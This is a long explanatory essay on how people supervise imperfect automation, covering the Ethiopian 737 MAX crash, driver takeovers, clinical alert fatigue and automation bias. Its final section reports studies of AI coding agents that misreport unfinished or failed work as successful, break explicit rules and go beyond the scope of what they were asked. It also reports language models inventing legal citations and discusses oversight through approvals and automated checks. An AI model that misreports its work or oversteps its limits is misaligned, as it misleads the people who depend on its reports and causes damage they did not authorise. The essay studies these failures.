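When the crew disconnected the motor, the stabiliser was at 2.3 units (one unit is one degree), about 2.7 units away from balance, and the captain was pulling with a force of about 80 pounds (36 kg). The first burst from MCAS had moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain had responded by trimming for two seconds, about as long as pilots usually hold the switches in ordinary flying. His later nine-second input cancelled the second burst but did not make up for the first.

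Correcting this by hand was slow work even in principle. One unit takes 15 turns of the wheel, so the crew needed about

2.7 × 15 ≈ 40 turns

For each second that MCAS moved the stabilizer, the pilots needed about four more turns of the trim wheel to reverse it by hand. The first officer tried the wheel for a few seconds and reported that it was not working. In tests for the investigation, even one turn was extremely difficult with the aircraft so far out of trim. Two pilots might have turned it together, but the captain needed both hands to hold the nose up.

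Electric trim would have been far easier, requiring almost no strength. The recorded positions and trim rates suggest that the captain's nine-second input recovered about 1.9 units. At that rate, he needed to hold the switches for roughly another 13 seconds before disconnecting the motor. That is several times longer than a pilot's usual press, and the warnings mentioned this step only as an option.

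After more than two minutes of pulling, the captain said the pitch was not enough and told the first officer to "put them up". A sound on the recording suggests the crew then returned the switches to normal, against the directive. They probably did this deliberately rather than because they had forgotten the directive. Ethiopia's investigators believed the crew could no longer bear the force on the controls and were looking for another way to relieve it. But the captain then trimmed for only about a second at a time, and MCAS acted again five seconds later.

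### Whether the crew could have saved the aircraft

Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause and called its activation "unrecoverable". AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes their analysis and the US team's comments. The US team agreed MCAS was part of the cause but said a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. They wanted the report to add the pilots' inadequate use of electric trim and engine power, and the airline's failure to prepare its crews.

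Both governments had a stake in the answer, because Ethiopia owns the airline and American regulators had approved the aircraft. The French investigators, who represented neither, accepted the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but agreed with the Americans that the crew's actions were important.

Asking when the aircraft became unrecoverable helps reconcile the two positions. Until the crew disconnected the motor, electric trim could override MCAS, as the captain's nine-second input had just done. The Ethiopian report questioned whether the electric trim was working properly, but Boeing's assessment found no trim fault that matched the recorded data. The Americans are therefore probably right about the first 38 seconds after MCAS activated.

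The Ethiopian position is much stronger for the minutes that followed. The crew had carried out the main instruction but were physically unable to do the next step, trimming by hand. Pilots in a simulator failed to land with the stabiliser in the same position and the motor disconnected. Slowing down might not have helped, since the investigators found the trim wheel very hard to turn at both 220 and 340 knots.

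Leaving the engines at take-off power is harder to defend, because both pilots called out the excessive speed and neither reduced it. But while the airspeed number on the captain's display was rising, the coloured band beside it indicated that the aircraft was flying dangerously slowly, and the stick shaker seemed to confirm this. If he thought the wing was about to stall, he had good reason not to reduce power.

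Pilots who later repeated the flight in a simulator said it felt instinctive to keep trimming until the force was gone. This supports the view that ordinary flying skills could have saved the aircraft. However, those pilots were re-creating a known accident and did not have to work out what was happening, so their experience is weaker evidence of what a surprised crew would probably do.

### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

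Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four categories, partly because it expected pilots to deal with it. The NTSB lists four of the assumptions behind this rating:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls normally.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
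- They would trim immediately to remove any extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the broken sensor that would cause it. The pilots therefore faced the failure in its most recognisable form, with no stick shaker or disagreeing instruments to deal with.

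The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with all three flights and found that none of the crews had responded as expected. Flight 610's crew repeatedly trimmed against MCAS but left the motor connected. The Ethiopian crew disconnected the motor before they had trimmed enough. The crew who survived did both, but only after several bursts. On the two flights that crashed, the missing part of the expected response decided the outcome.

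Three flights are far too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but they cast serious doubt on a safety rating that depended on an immediate and complete response. This is compatible with the US team's view that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered, because a manufacturer needs to know how often crews will succeed, not just whether they can. In November 2020, the FAA (2020) replaced the earlier directive with one that required new flight control software and revised procedures.

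### Practised emergencies in an unfamiliar form

The Ethiopian crew had only read about the fault. Training can help, but Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, found that the benefit depends on what people practise. They tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on three emergencies that airlines regularly train for: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as training sessions usually present them and in less predictable circumstances.

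In the familiar version, the pilots responded appropriately and similarly to one another. When the emergencies were unexpected, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots had practised the correct actions many times, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Casner and his colleagues suggested that because pilots in routine training already know what is coming, they can rehearse the response without having to recognise the problem or choose what to do.

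Boeing's simulator test had a similar weakness. The stabiliser moved by itself with no other warnings, which is close to a textbook runaway. Handling that well is weak evidence of how pilots would handle a flight that begins with a false stall warning. A more useful exercise would start with the broken sensor and leave the pilots to discover the trim problem. It would also have to come at an unpredictable point in the session, or they would learn to expect it.

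With eighteen pilots, the experiment could reveal a large difference but not measure it precisely. It is better evidence against judging a crew's readiness by a test whose contents they know than evidence that training is useless, since it had no untrained pilots for comparison.

### Remembering at the right moment

Remembering to use a procedure later takes a different kind of memory from knowing the procedure. Psychologists call it prospective memory. A control-room operator who should check a gauge after every pump restart depends on it. If asked, the operator could say exactly what to do and why. But nobody asks when the pump restarts, so the restart itself has to remind the operator, who may be busy with something else.

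Prospective memory can fail even when the intention is only minutes old. In 1991, a controller at Los Angeles airport told a small airliner to wait on a runway. Busy with other traffic, she forgot it was there and cleared a Boeing 737 to land on the same runway, where the two collided. A better manual would not have helped, because she already had the knowledge she needed.

A written reminder may not be enough. In *Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation*, Loft, Smith and Bhaskara (2011) had participants accept aircraft into their sector, hand them on and watch for conflicts. For certain aircraft, participants had to remember to replace the routine action with a different one. Some had an on-screen aid listing these aircraft and what to do with them.

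Having the list available to consult did not reduce errors, but having it flash when a listed aircraft needed accepting did. The flashing list also interfered less with the rest of the job, probably because participants no longer had to keep checking for the special aircraft. Their task closely resembled a supervisor's, with a rare exception among routine work, although they were not managing real traffic.

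A bulletin on a tablet is like the list that did not flash. A message that the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have been closer to the flashing list, but a software error kept it from appearing on the Ethiopian flight. The message would have pointed to the source of the confusion, although it would not have shown the crew how to trim. Such a reminder is easier to provide for a fault tied to a place, because a car's navigation system can detect when the car is approaching the bad junction.

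Where no device can give the signal, people can try to use the situation itself as a cue. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links a specific cue to a specific action in advance. For example, a driver might plan, "If I pass the last exit before the junction, I will put both hands on the wheel."

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*. On average, the plans improved people's success at achieving their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, a typical person who takes a minute to write down a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. However, most of the goals were about things like health and study, so the figure should not be applied to emergencies.

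A plan also needs the right cue. The plan "If the aircraft trims nose-down by itself, I will hold the trim switch until the column is light, then disconnect the motor" would have covered the step that the Ethiopian crew left unfinished. It would not have helped them during the first 76 seconds, when the aircraft was behaving differently. Similarly, a driver who plans to act when the car starts to drift must still notice the drift in time. Planning to act at the landmark before the junction avoids this problem.

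### How little time can remain

The Ethiopian crew had minutes, although much of that time was of little use once they could no longer correct the stabiliser. A driver may have only a few seconds. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured how people use those seconds. Participants sat in a simulator while the car steered itself round a bend. At some point it began to drift without warning, and they had to pull a paddle to take over before it left the road.

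The researchers varied how quickly the car drifted. If F is the number of seconds the car would have taken to leave the road without any intervention, and T is the number of seconds still left when the driver took over, the average result was

T ≈ 0.33 + 0.36 × F

When the car would have left the road in 4.7 seconds, a typical driver took over after 2.7 seconds and had 2.0 left to steer. When it would have left in 2.5 seconds, the driver took over after about 1.3 seconds and had 1.2 left. People responded sooner when the drift was faster, but they still had less time to steer. Each extra second available gave them only about a third of a second more to steer, because they used the rest before reacting.

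Some drivers took over much later than average. The standard deviation of the time left was about 30% of its average, which implies that in the 2.5-second case roughly one takeover in 40 would happen with less than half a second to go. Drivers took about 0.6 seconds on average to reach the peak of their first steering correction, and a real car is wider than the single point that represented it in the simulator, so some of these takeovers would probably come too late on a real road.

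Mole and colleagues attributed about 61% of the variation in response times to differences between responses by the same person, and 35% to differences between people. Choosing quick drivers would therefore remove only part of the risk. A driver who has caught a fault in good time, as Huang did in February, can't assume the next response will be as fast.

Drivers responded slightly worse when they also had to listen for certain letters and count them. They took over about a tenth of a second later, and they turned the wheel about 12% less than drivers who took over with the same amount of time left. This mental task left their eyes free, so a phone call could plausibly have a similar effect even if the driver never looks away from the road.

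In the simulator, the car left the road in only nine trials (0.25%). But every trial lasted 15 seconds and contained a drift, even if some drifts were too slight to need a quick response. The participants had no expectation mismatch to make them wait, and they hadn't gone through months without incident, when they might have stopped watching. Their response times are close to the best a supervisor could achieve. A driver who first wonders whether the car will straighten itself uses up some of the few seconds available to respond.

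## Clinicians and alerts known to be unreliable

The drivers in that simulator had only a second or two to take over. A doctor who gets a computer warning about a prescription can usually take a minute to look the drug up and then respond with a mouse click, so slow reactions seldom explain why clinicians let a known flaw through.

Clinical software can fail in two ways that call for opposite responses. It may warn of danger where there is none, and clinicians who have learned this may rely too heavily on that knowledge and dismiss a correct alert. Software that is usually right may also give wrong advice or fail to warn, and clinicians may go along with it because they make too little use of what they have heard about its mistakes.

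### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record for problems such as an allergy to the drug or a dangerous interaction with another drug the patient takes. If it finds one, it interrupts the doctor with an alert. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated version of such a system for *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Its alerts named the general type of problem and then gave the details. The doctor could remove the drug, or keep it by typing a reason for overriding the alert.

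The software relies only on the patient's record. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble, in which case the interaction alert is technically correct but useless.

Dangerous orders are also rare, so most alerts are false even if the software is quite good. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 orders are dangerous, and the software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 20% of the safe ones. It would then produce 9 correct alerts and 198 false ones.

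| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe orders | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 207 | 793 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 207 alerts, or about 4%, are true. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. In general,

positive predictive value = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

where b is the share of orders that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous orders that the software flags, and f is the share of safe orders that it flags by mistake. Because b is so small, the false flags matter far more than the misses. Software that caught all ten dangerous orders would raise the value only to 4.8%. Cutting the false flags from 20% of safe orders to 5% would raise it to about 15%. The same arithmetic applies to any frequent warning about a rare event, including an AI agent's approval requests.

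In the table, an order has a 1% chance of being dangerous before the check, and about a 0.13% chance (1 in 793) if no alert appears. A doctor who concludes from experience that most alerts are false and that unflagged orders are nearly always safe is right about both. Both kinds of failure among clinicians can therefore result from the same accurate understanding of the software.

People respond less to an alarm that has often been false. Researchers call this the false-alarm effect. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), mentions one form of it, called probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it turns out to be right. This is a poor strategy for anyone who does not read the alerts. A doctor who accepted a random 4% of the 207 alerts would cancel about nine orders, and on average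 fewer than one of them would be dangerous.

Nurses face the same problem with monitors that patients wear. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, includes 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient was getting worse, and in some hospitals deliberately switched alarms off.

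### What it means that most overrides are correct

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to research that Ancker and colleagues cite. Most of these overrides are probably correct, which is the usual defence of them, but this is much less reassuring than it sounds.

A doctor who overrides all 207 alerts in the example without reading any of them is right 198 times, so 96% of the overrides are appropriate. A second doctor, who reads every alert and judges it perfectly, overrides the 198 false ones and cancels the nine dangerous orders, so 100% of the overrides are appropriate. A hospital that tracked only this percentage would see almost no difference between the two doctors, even though the first let through every dangerous order the software caught.

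Knowing how often clinicians accept true alerts would be more useful, but this requires someone to check patients' records to decide which alerts were true, and few researchers do this. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians. Ten gave override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. A high override rate alone shows that clinicians disagree with the software, but not whether they are right to do so.

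Whether a doctor ought to read every alert depends on how long that takes. There are 23 alerts for each dangerous order in the example. If each takes 20 seconds to read and judge, the doctor spends

23 × 20 = 460 seconds

or less than eight minutes, to find one dangerous order. That is a good use of time if the order would have put someone in hospital. It is a worse one if the harm would be mild, or if the doctor already knew about the interaction and had planned blood tests to watch for it.

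When the same alert comes back for the same patient, a doctor who checked the drug combination in March and found it acceptable has little to gain from checking it again in June, unless the patient's condition or the dose has changed. Dismissing the repeat unread can be sensible. But a new alert may look much like a repeat and takes the same click to dismiss, so the doctor may dismiss it unread too.

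### Workload, repetition or the alert itself

Clinicians' failure to respond to alerts is commonly called "alert fatigue", but the term covers several explanations with different remedies. If clinicians are too busy to read alerts, they need more time. If they get used to a particular alert and stop noticing it, the hospital could change how it looks. If most alerts are useless, the hospital should remove the useless ones.

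Ancker and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations using records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the centres' software issued about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. It also issued almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations or tests for people with diabetes. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts.

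Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about 17% of reminders for clinicians at the lower quartile and 35% for those at the upper quartile. If the pattern holds across that range, clinicians at the upper quartile were about a third less likely to accept a reminder than those at the lower quartile.

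The records also show that clinicians who had overridden a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it still overrode 58%. These clinicians had the "seen" grade of knowledge about the alert, and most had already decided that it was unhelpful. Click data can't show whether those who overrode nearly every repeat had judged the case once and saw no reason to change their minds, or no longer read the alert.

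The number of patients or visits clinicians had per year made no detectable difference to how often they accepted alerts. But an annual total is a crude measure of how rushed a clinician is, since a part-time doctor may see few patients and still run late all day. Ancker and colleagues had no data on interruptions or time pressure, so they can't rule out that hurry matters.

Part of the link between repeats and acceptance may also arise because ignored reminders are repeated. A reminder to order an overdue test will probably reappear if the clinician ignores it, so clinicians who ignore reminders would receive more of them, and more repeats, even if repetition had no effect on attention. This explanation remains possible because the study compared clinicians with one another and did not change what any of them saw.

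Evidence that people gradually stop responding to a familiar alert is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Older patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season, which could explain the decline. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of others a year, so they may have become used to reminders in general long before the new ones arrived.

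*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) reports a longer decline, among 178 physicians tracked for 36 weeks. The alerts identified patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7% with each period of the study but was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%, according to the trade publication Health Data Management. Physicians apparently kept responding to the alerts after they had largely stopped referring patients. Some may have run out of suitable patients, and a busy physician has less reason to keep acting on an alert that helps researchers than on one that protects the patient.

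Removing useless alerts seems an obvious remedy, but its effect is easy to misjudge. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. That would have happened even if no pharmacist became more attentive. If pharmacists accept seven of 100 daily alerts and the hospital deletes 50 that they always override, they will accept seven of the remaining 50, which is 14%. The pharmacists would save time, but they might catch no more dangerous orders than before.

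A chart review by Miller and others, which Ancker and colleagues also cite, gives better evidence that unimportant alerts do harm, because expert reviewers judged which overrides were mistakes. The only factor associated with mistaken overrides was the number of unimportant alerts arriving at the same time.

Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is sometimes the wrong explanation for overrides. If fatigue were the only cause, clinicians should override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, but in one study of outpatient prescribing the rates differed by type. Clinicians overrode other types more often than drug-interaction alerts, but drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides. Clinicians may therefore have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alerts may not have made it clear. Showing fewer interaction alerts would fix neither problem and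 could remove some true warnings.

Interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia also draw attention to how hospitals design alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one doctor complained of an alert about a patient's resuscitation status that appeared when they opened the chart. The doctor had opened the chart "with a very specific goal", and updating that status was not a priority just then. Even if the alert was correct and important, the doctor had a reason to close it. To act on it later, they would have had to remember it without a prompt.

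On balance, badly targeted and badly timed alerts explain more of the problem than the number of patients a clinician sees. The evidence that workload contributes is weaker than the evidence that clutter does, since none of these studies measured workload from hour to hour. Responses also vary by profession. Nurse practitioners in New York were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, although they still dismissed about 99% of them.

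### Following an aid that is wrong or silent

Lyell and colleagues studied the opposite mistake. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one drug dangerous enough to avoid under all circumstances. The students learned at the start that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. This gave them the "told" grade of knowledge, although nobody told them which errors to expect.

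For three of the patients there were no alerts, and the students knew it. For another three, the software flagged the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one.

| What the software did | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no alerts at all | 49% | 7% |
| Flagged the dangerous drug | 8% | 5% |
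| Flagged the safe drug instead | 78% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the mistakes, but students did worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts. Each time, they could have found the right answer in the drug reference, which was one click away.

The students went along with the software's errors even when they were not busy. Lyell and colleagues interrupted them with a dose calculation for some patients and gave them a list of eight drugs instead of three for others, but neither change made a significant difference to how often they followed the errors. In Parasuraman's experiment, by contrast, people monitoring engine gauges missed faults mainly when they also had to steer and pump fuel. One difference is that anyone could see a pointer move, whereas many of the students could not recognise a dangerous prescription without help. When they had no alerts, they missed about half of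 the dangerous prescriptions. People who can't judge the answer themselves have to look it up or trust the aid, and trusting the aid is quicker.

The 78% figure probably reflects more than the missing alert. In each of those cases the software also raised a false alarm about another drug, and students who dealt with that alarm may have thought they had found the problem. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes a similar error among radiologists, called satisfaction of search, in which they are less likely to detect a second abnormality once they have detected one. A version of the experiment in which the software missed the dangerous drug and gave no other alert would show how much harm the missing alert does by itself.

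These results do not mean that the students would have been safer without alerts. Let x be the share of dangerous drugs that the software misses. Students would miss as many with the software as without it when

8.3 × (1 − x) + 77.8 × x = 49.1

which gives x ≈ 0.59. Alerts that missed anything less than 59% of the dangerous drugs would still have reduced the number that students let through, assuming that students relied on worse software just as much. The price would be many patients going without a drug they needed, because students usually obeyed the false alarms.

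The students were far more obedient than the clinicians in New York, who accepted less than 1% of drug alerts. The students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate, and only seven of the 120 had any previous training in electronic prescribing, whereas the New York clinicians each received around 1,000 drug alerts a year. A few months of real alerts might well teach the students to dismiss them, but not necessarily to look for dangers that the software had missed. In most hospitals, nothing on the screen shows that the software has missed a danger, so clinicians have far more opportunities to learn about false alarms than about missed dangers.

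### How far expertise and training help

A 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and others, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that experienced clinicians are harder to mislead, but only up to a point. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were on a standard scale, after seeing a rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually chosen those ratings themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

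| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. The AI product was fictitious, and its suggestions were wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product would mislead them. The radiologists had no warning of a specific flaw. They had ten examples of the system being right, which resembles the half-hour of faultless driving in Gothenburg.

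Similar results come from other specialities. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing supposed AI advice. Wrong advice lowered their rate of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and raised their confidence by almost six. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports on a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Wrong explanations persuaded people with more clinical training much less, but still had some effect on them.

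Whether the advice comes from a machine may not matter much. Shin cites a study in which physicians who received inaccurate advice on chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. Research on automation bias may therefore partly measure how people treat advice from any source they think is competent.

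None of these clinicians had learned much about how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan, recruited 44 physicians who had learned about this in a 20-hour course on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

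The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half saw the advice unaltered, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six patients. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). These scores are averages over six patients, but the flawed advice contained errors for only three of them. If it had no effect on scores for the other three, it lowered scores for the patients with errors by about 28 points.

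The effect was therefore still large after twenty hours of training. The trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect. It also can't show whether physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because all of them had access to it. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the results don't measure how often a language model makes such mistakes.

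The course was also general, like the lists of limits drivers learned in earlier experiments. It taught physicians that a language model can be wrong, which does not help them much in deciding whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Explaining the advice has not solved that problem either. Jabbour and others gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, as Physician's Weekly reports. Each clinician saw three predictions from a standard AI model and three from one with a systematic bias. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with the biased model, and explanations did not prevent this, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023).

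### When the same AI error keeps returning

To test properly how clinicians respond to a known flaw, researchers would have to let them discover a specific AI error, confirm that they understood it, and see what they did when it returned. No such experiment seems to have been published. The closest is probably *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), in which physicians saw the same error many times and had the evidence to discover it.

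In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians recruited online each saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately found out whether that patient had recovered.

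The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. Physicians who considered the AI reliable were no more likely to give the drug than those who did not.

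In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Another 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

Vinas and colleagues reasonably conclude that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI, but that evidence was hard to use. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others, and would have seen about 19 of the first group and 12 of the second recover. The recovery rates are about the same, but the physician had to keep count to notice. With so few patients, chance alone would also make the two rates differ by more than 14 percentage points about a third of the time.

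Following the labels also made the error harder to discover. Physicians in the second experiment had to see what happened to people who did not get the drug to find out that it was useless. They treated most of the "highly sensitive" patients, typically leaving only six or seven of the 30 untreated. A supervisor who usually takes an aid's advice rarely learns what would have happened otherwise, so an error can recur many times without becoming a known flaw. The students in Youmans and Ohlsson's juice factory had a similar problem.

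Errors that people can see for themselves are a harder test of the supervisor. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) used a simple task that required no medical knowledge. Participants, who were not clinicians, looked at images of tissue containing dark and light cells and reported which colour was more common. An AI suggested answers for some of the images. It was wrong all ten times the mixture was 40% of one colour and 60% of the other, and right about every other mixture.

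In one experiment, 99 people first did the task without the AI and got 7% of the images with that mixture wrong. When the AI began making suggestions, the same people got 37% wrong. They had just shown they could do the task, so inability does not explain the increase. People who had the AI from the start made more mistakes on the last five wrong suggestions than on the first five.

Many of them knew the AI was making mistakes. Of all 197 participants in that experiment, 81% said afterwards they had noticed some. Even if the other 19% got every one of these images wrong while the AI was advising them, they would account for only 19 of the 37 percentage points, so the people who noticed mistakes must have got at least a fifth of the images wrong.

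Some may have noticed only towards the end, and participants were not asked whether they had worked out which mixture caused the problem. They were also not treating real patients. Even so, this is one of the few results in which people repeatedly saw an AI make the same error and many kept accepting it.

The effect partly persisted after the advice stopped. In another of their experiments, Vicente and Matute took the AI away after 60 images. People who had used it then got 18% of the images with the troublesome mixture wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. They may have needed time to readjust to looking carefully, or they may have learned the AI's mistake as the right answer. A supervisor who has learned the mistake this way might not recognize it when it recurs.

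## People supervising AI systems that fail in known ways

Vicente and Matute's participants judged one image at a time and could see all the information they needed, whereas a person who supervises an AI agent has to judge a long series of actions, most of which they don't see.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool such as a file editor or an email account, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. A coding agent fixing a bug might read 20 files, change three, run the tests and then summarize its work.

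The supervisor has four main ways to keep control:

- Approval requests: the software pauses before an action, such as running a command or sending a file, and asks the person to allow it.
- Interruption: the person watches the agent work and stops it when something looks wrong.
- The log: the person reads a record of what the agent did at each step.
- Review: the person checks the finished work.

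*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% required approvals or warnings before risky actions, 57% watched the agent and stepped in when needed, and 56% inspected the lines of code it had changed. Only 20% logged or audited its actions. Users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) typically looked up the one step they had a question about rather than reading the whole log. A log therefore mostly helps someone who already suspects a particular problem.

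### Failures that users meet again and again

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected records of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done, which yielded 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

In 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by describing something as finished or successful when it wasn't. For example, an agent would report that an upload or a test had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it had failed. Users are familiar with this problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

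Agents also exceed their instructions. They broke an explicit rule in 38% of the episodes and went beyond the scope of the request in 10%, though some episodes fell into more than one category. One developer wanted a minimal change to a single database column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Other agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had exceeded an explicit limit on what it could do without permission.

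A third failure, invented sources, affects anyone who uses a language model for research. The model cites an article or court case that does not exist, in exactly the format of a real one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom had received a citation to a non-existent article. This person said the discovery "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things.

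Two lawyers in the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers replied that they could not find several of the cases, and the judge ordered the two to provide copies. One of the two asked ChatGPT for the text of the decisions, and they filed what it produced. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. They had been warned about these specific citations, but the lawyer who did the research said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make cases up, so he, like the students in the juice factory, had seen the fault without diagnosing it.

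Courts have since penalised many other lawyers for the same mistake. The number of cases mainly shows how poorly public warnings work, because most of those lawyers may never have encountered an invented citation before. To measure how often lawyers repeat the mistake, researchers would have to track those who had already been caught once.

Tang and colleagues found that when a developer objected to something in one coding session, the chance of an objection in the project's next session was 52%, compared with 34% otherwise. Each kind of failure was also followed by another of the same kind more often than expected by chance. Some projects may be harder than others, and the next session may have involved a different developer, but many users evidently see the same problems return.

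The study can't show how often users miss these problems, because its records contain only failures that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. Accident reports have the opposite gap, since they leave out the flights on which somebody stepped in. The chat showed how the problem ended in 9% of episodes. The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of those episodes, and without any objection in only 3%.

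### Approving almost everything

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This closely resembles alert fatigue among clinicians.

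Knowing what people do with the dangerous requests is more useful than the 97% figure, which, like overridden drug alerts, does not prove that anyone was careless.

Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment. In each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

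Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, so people protecting their own company's files would probably do better. But the testers' task was easier in one way, because the danger was visible in the request itself.

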